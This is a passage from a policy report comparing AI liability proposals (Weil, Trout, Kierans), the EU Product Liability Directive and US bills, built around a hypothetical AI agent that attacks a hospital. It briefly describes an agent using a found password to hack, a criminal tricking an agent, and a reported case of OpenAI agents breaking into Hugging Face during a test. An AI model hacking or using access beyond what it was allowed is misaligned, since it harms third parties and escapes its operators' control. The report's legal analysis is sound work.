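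The extra damages depend almost entirely on the 0.2 percent estimate. They would be $200 million if the jury chose 0.02 percent and $20 billion if it chose 2 percent. Weil calls the estimate a formidable challenge but replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on one, at least implicitly. He adds that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. That is true, but a jury also needs a more accurate estimate, because a tenfold error changes the damages tenfold. A regulator who requires a five-minute cutoff needs only a rough judgment that the cutoff is worthwhile.

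The proposal also works only if there are many small accidents for every catastrophe. If there were 1,000 small accidents for each $1 trillion catastrophe, a developer would have to pay an average of $1 billion per accident, but if there were only ten, the average would be $100 billion, which few companies could afford. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. To reduce this problem, he would base damages on how closely the small accident is linked to the catastrophe.

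Courts would resist as well. American law usually reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and judges are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. In Weil's example, the multiple is 200. He thinks state courts could change these rules themselves, but he prefers legislation so that developers know the cost in advance.

### Whether to cap liability

Trout proposes capped strict liability and compulsory insurance, but only for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, or the target, such as critical infrastructure. The hospital case might qualify because of its target. A court can easily check a dollar figure or a list of targets, but deciding whether an event "easily could have" caused catastrophic losses again requires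 a judgment of probability.

Only the developer would be liable, so the billing company would owe nothing for leaving the password where the agent could find it. Trout accepts this because companies have less influence over the agents they use as those agents become more autonomous. The hospital could still receive less compensation if it made its own losses worse, for instance by failing to restore its backups.

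Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects they would just develop less AI. Weil thinks society should want less development when the risks are that large. He opposes any cap because nobody can write rules that make AI safe, as nuclear regulators can for reactors. He thinks a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. The disagreement hardly matters for Alder, since a company worth $5 billion would go bankrupt long before it had paid $200 billion. The cap mainly limits what insurers and the very largest developers would pay.

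Kierans and colleagues propose limiting liability only for developers that document their safety decisions and obtain federal certification. A court could apply this rule by checking for a certificate. Kierans and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act as evidence that a cap can encourage companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily, but reactor operators already needed a license and had to buy insurance. The incentive would also depend on the quality of the certification, because a careless company with good paperwork could still qualify for the cap if auditors approved it.

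### Innovation, misuse and open weights

Critics often object that strict liability would discourage useful AI. Weil replies that developers would hold back only when the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when society should want them to. But a developer doesn't receive all the benefits. Suppose an agent produces benefits worth $100 million a year, of which its developer, Alder, earns $20 million, and causes an average of $30 million a year in harm. Strict liability would lead Alder to withdraw the agent, and society would lose a net $70 million a year. Weil would subsidize products with such benefits rather than excuse their developers from liability. That could work if officials can identify which products deserve subsidies.

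Liability is harder to settle when a third party misuses the AI, for example if a criminal tricks Alder's agent into attacking the hospital. Weil thinks a developer that had run the standard tests would probably not be liable under current negligence law, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators are responsible for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and want AI developers to have similar responsibility. But a court would then have to decide what security is adequate, which is again a question of how much care the developer should have taken. A fixed duty, such as checking customers' identities and suspending accounts after an attack, would be easier to apply.

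A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot suspend the accounts of people who misuse the model, and an insurer would have to price harm by users it could never inspect. Weil thinks the developer could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version to build a weapon. He sees no realistic claim against the developer if the release only helped rivals catch up and another company then rushed out a dangerous product, so he suggests that open release may need direct regulation. If insurance were compulsory, the developer would need it before publishing, and a university or volunteer group might be unable to afford it.

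### The European rules from December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. It treats software as a product, and according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), this includes software supplied through the cloud. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness.

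In the example, the patient could claim under the directive. The hospital would have to rely on other national law, because only natural persons can use the directive and it excludes data and property used for professional purposes.

The patient must prove that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test doesn't call for a probability, but it leaves judges to decide what people may expect from a new technology. The directive also makes the proof easier:

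- If the patient's claim is plausible, a court can order Alder to disclose relevant evidence. If Alder refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

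Alder can try to rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defense could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer might argue that existing evaluations were too weak to reveal the defect. The defense is narrower for a model that Alder runs on its own computers, because knowledge gained while Alder still controls the model also counts. Countries may also exclude or limit the defense. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it with an exception for genetic engineering.

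A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It prohibits limits on liability to the injured person but doesn't require insurance, so a patient with a large claim could still go unpaid if the developer is bankrupt. Countries may use compensation funds in such cases.

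The rules may not take effect everywhere on time. Reed Smith found that less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting them, and 12 other countries had prepared drafts.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have given people suing over high-risk AI systems access to the developer's documentation. If the developer refused, courts would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act is enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

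One Green member wants a new law to cover testing and development. That would fill a gap, because a manufacturer can avoid liability under the product directive by proving that it had not put the product on the market or into service. Such a law could cover incidents like the one in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test.

### American bills

The US Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. At a hearing on September 30, Senator Josh Hawley argued that if an AI agent crashes "a hospital ER", the people who recklessly made it should be responsible (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

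Hawley's bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would make developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable only if it failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack. A rough evaluation could establish the second condition. If the bill required actual knowledge, a developer could protect itself by not testing, but "reason to know" makes that harder. To apply the first condition, a court would still have to decide what counts as reasonable care.

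A New Jersey bill, A5607, comes closer to strict liability. It would make a chatbot provider liable for injuries to users even if the provider had taken all reasonable care, according to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. The provision wouldn't help the hospital, which wasn't a user of Alder's agent. The bill was still in committee after October 19.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is aimed at cases more like the hospital's. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.
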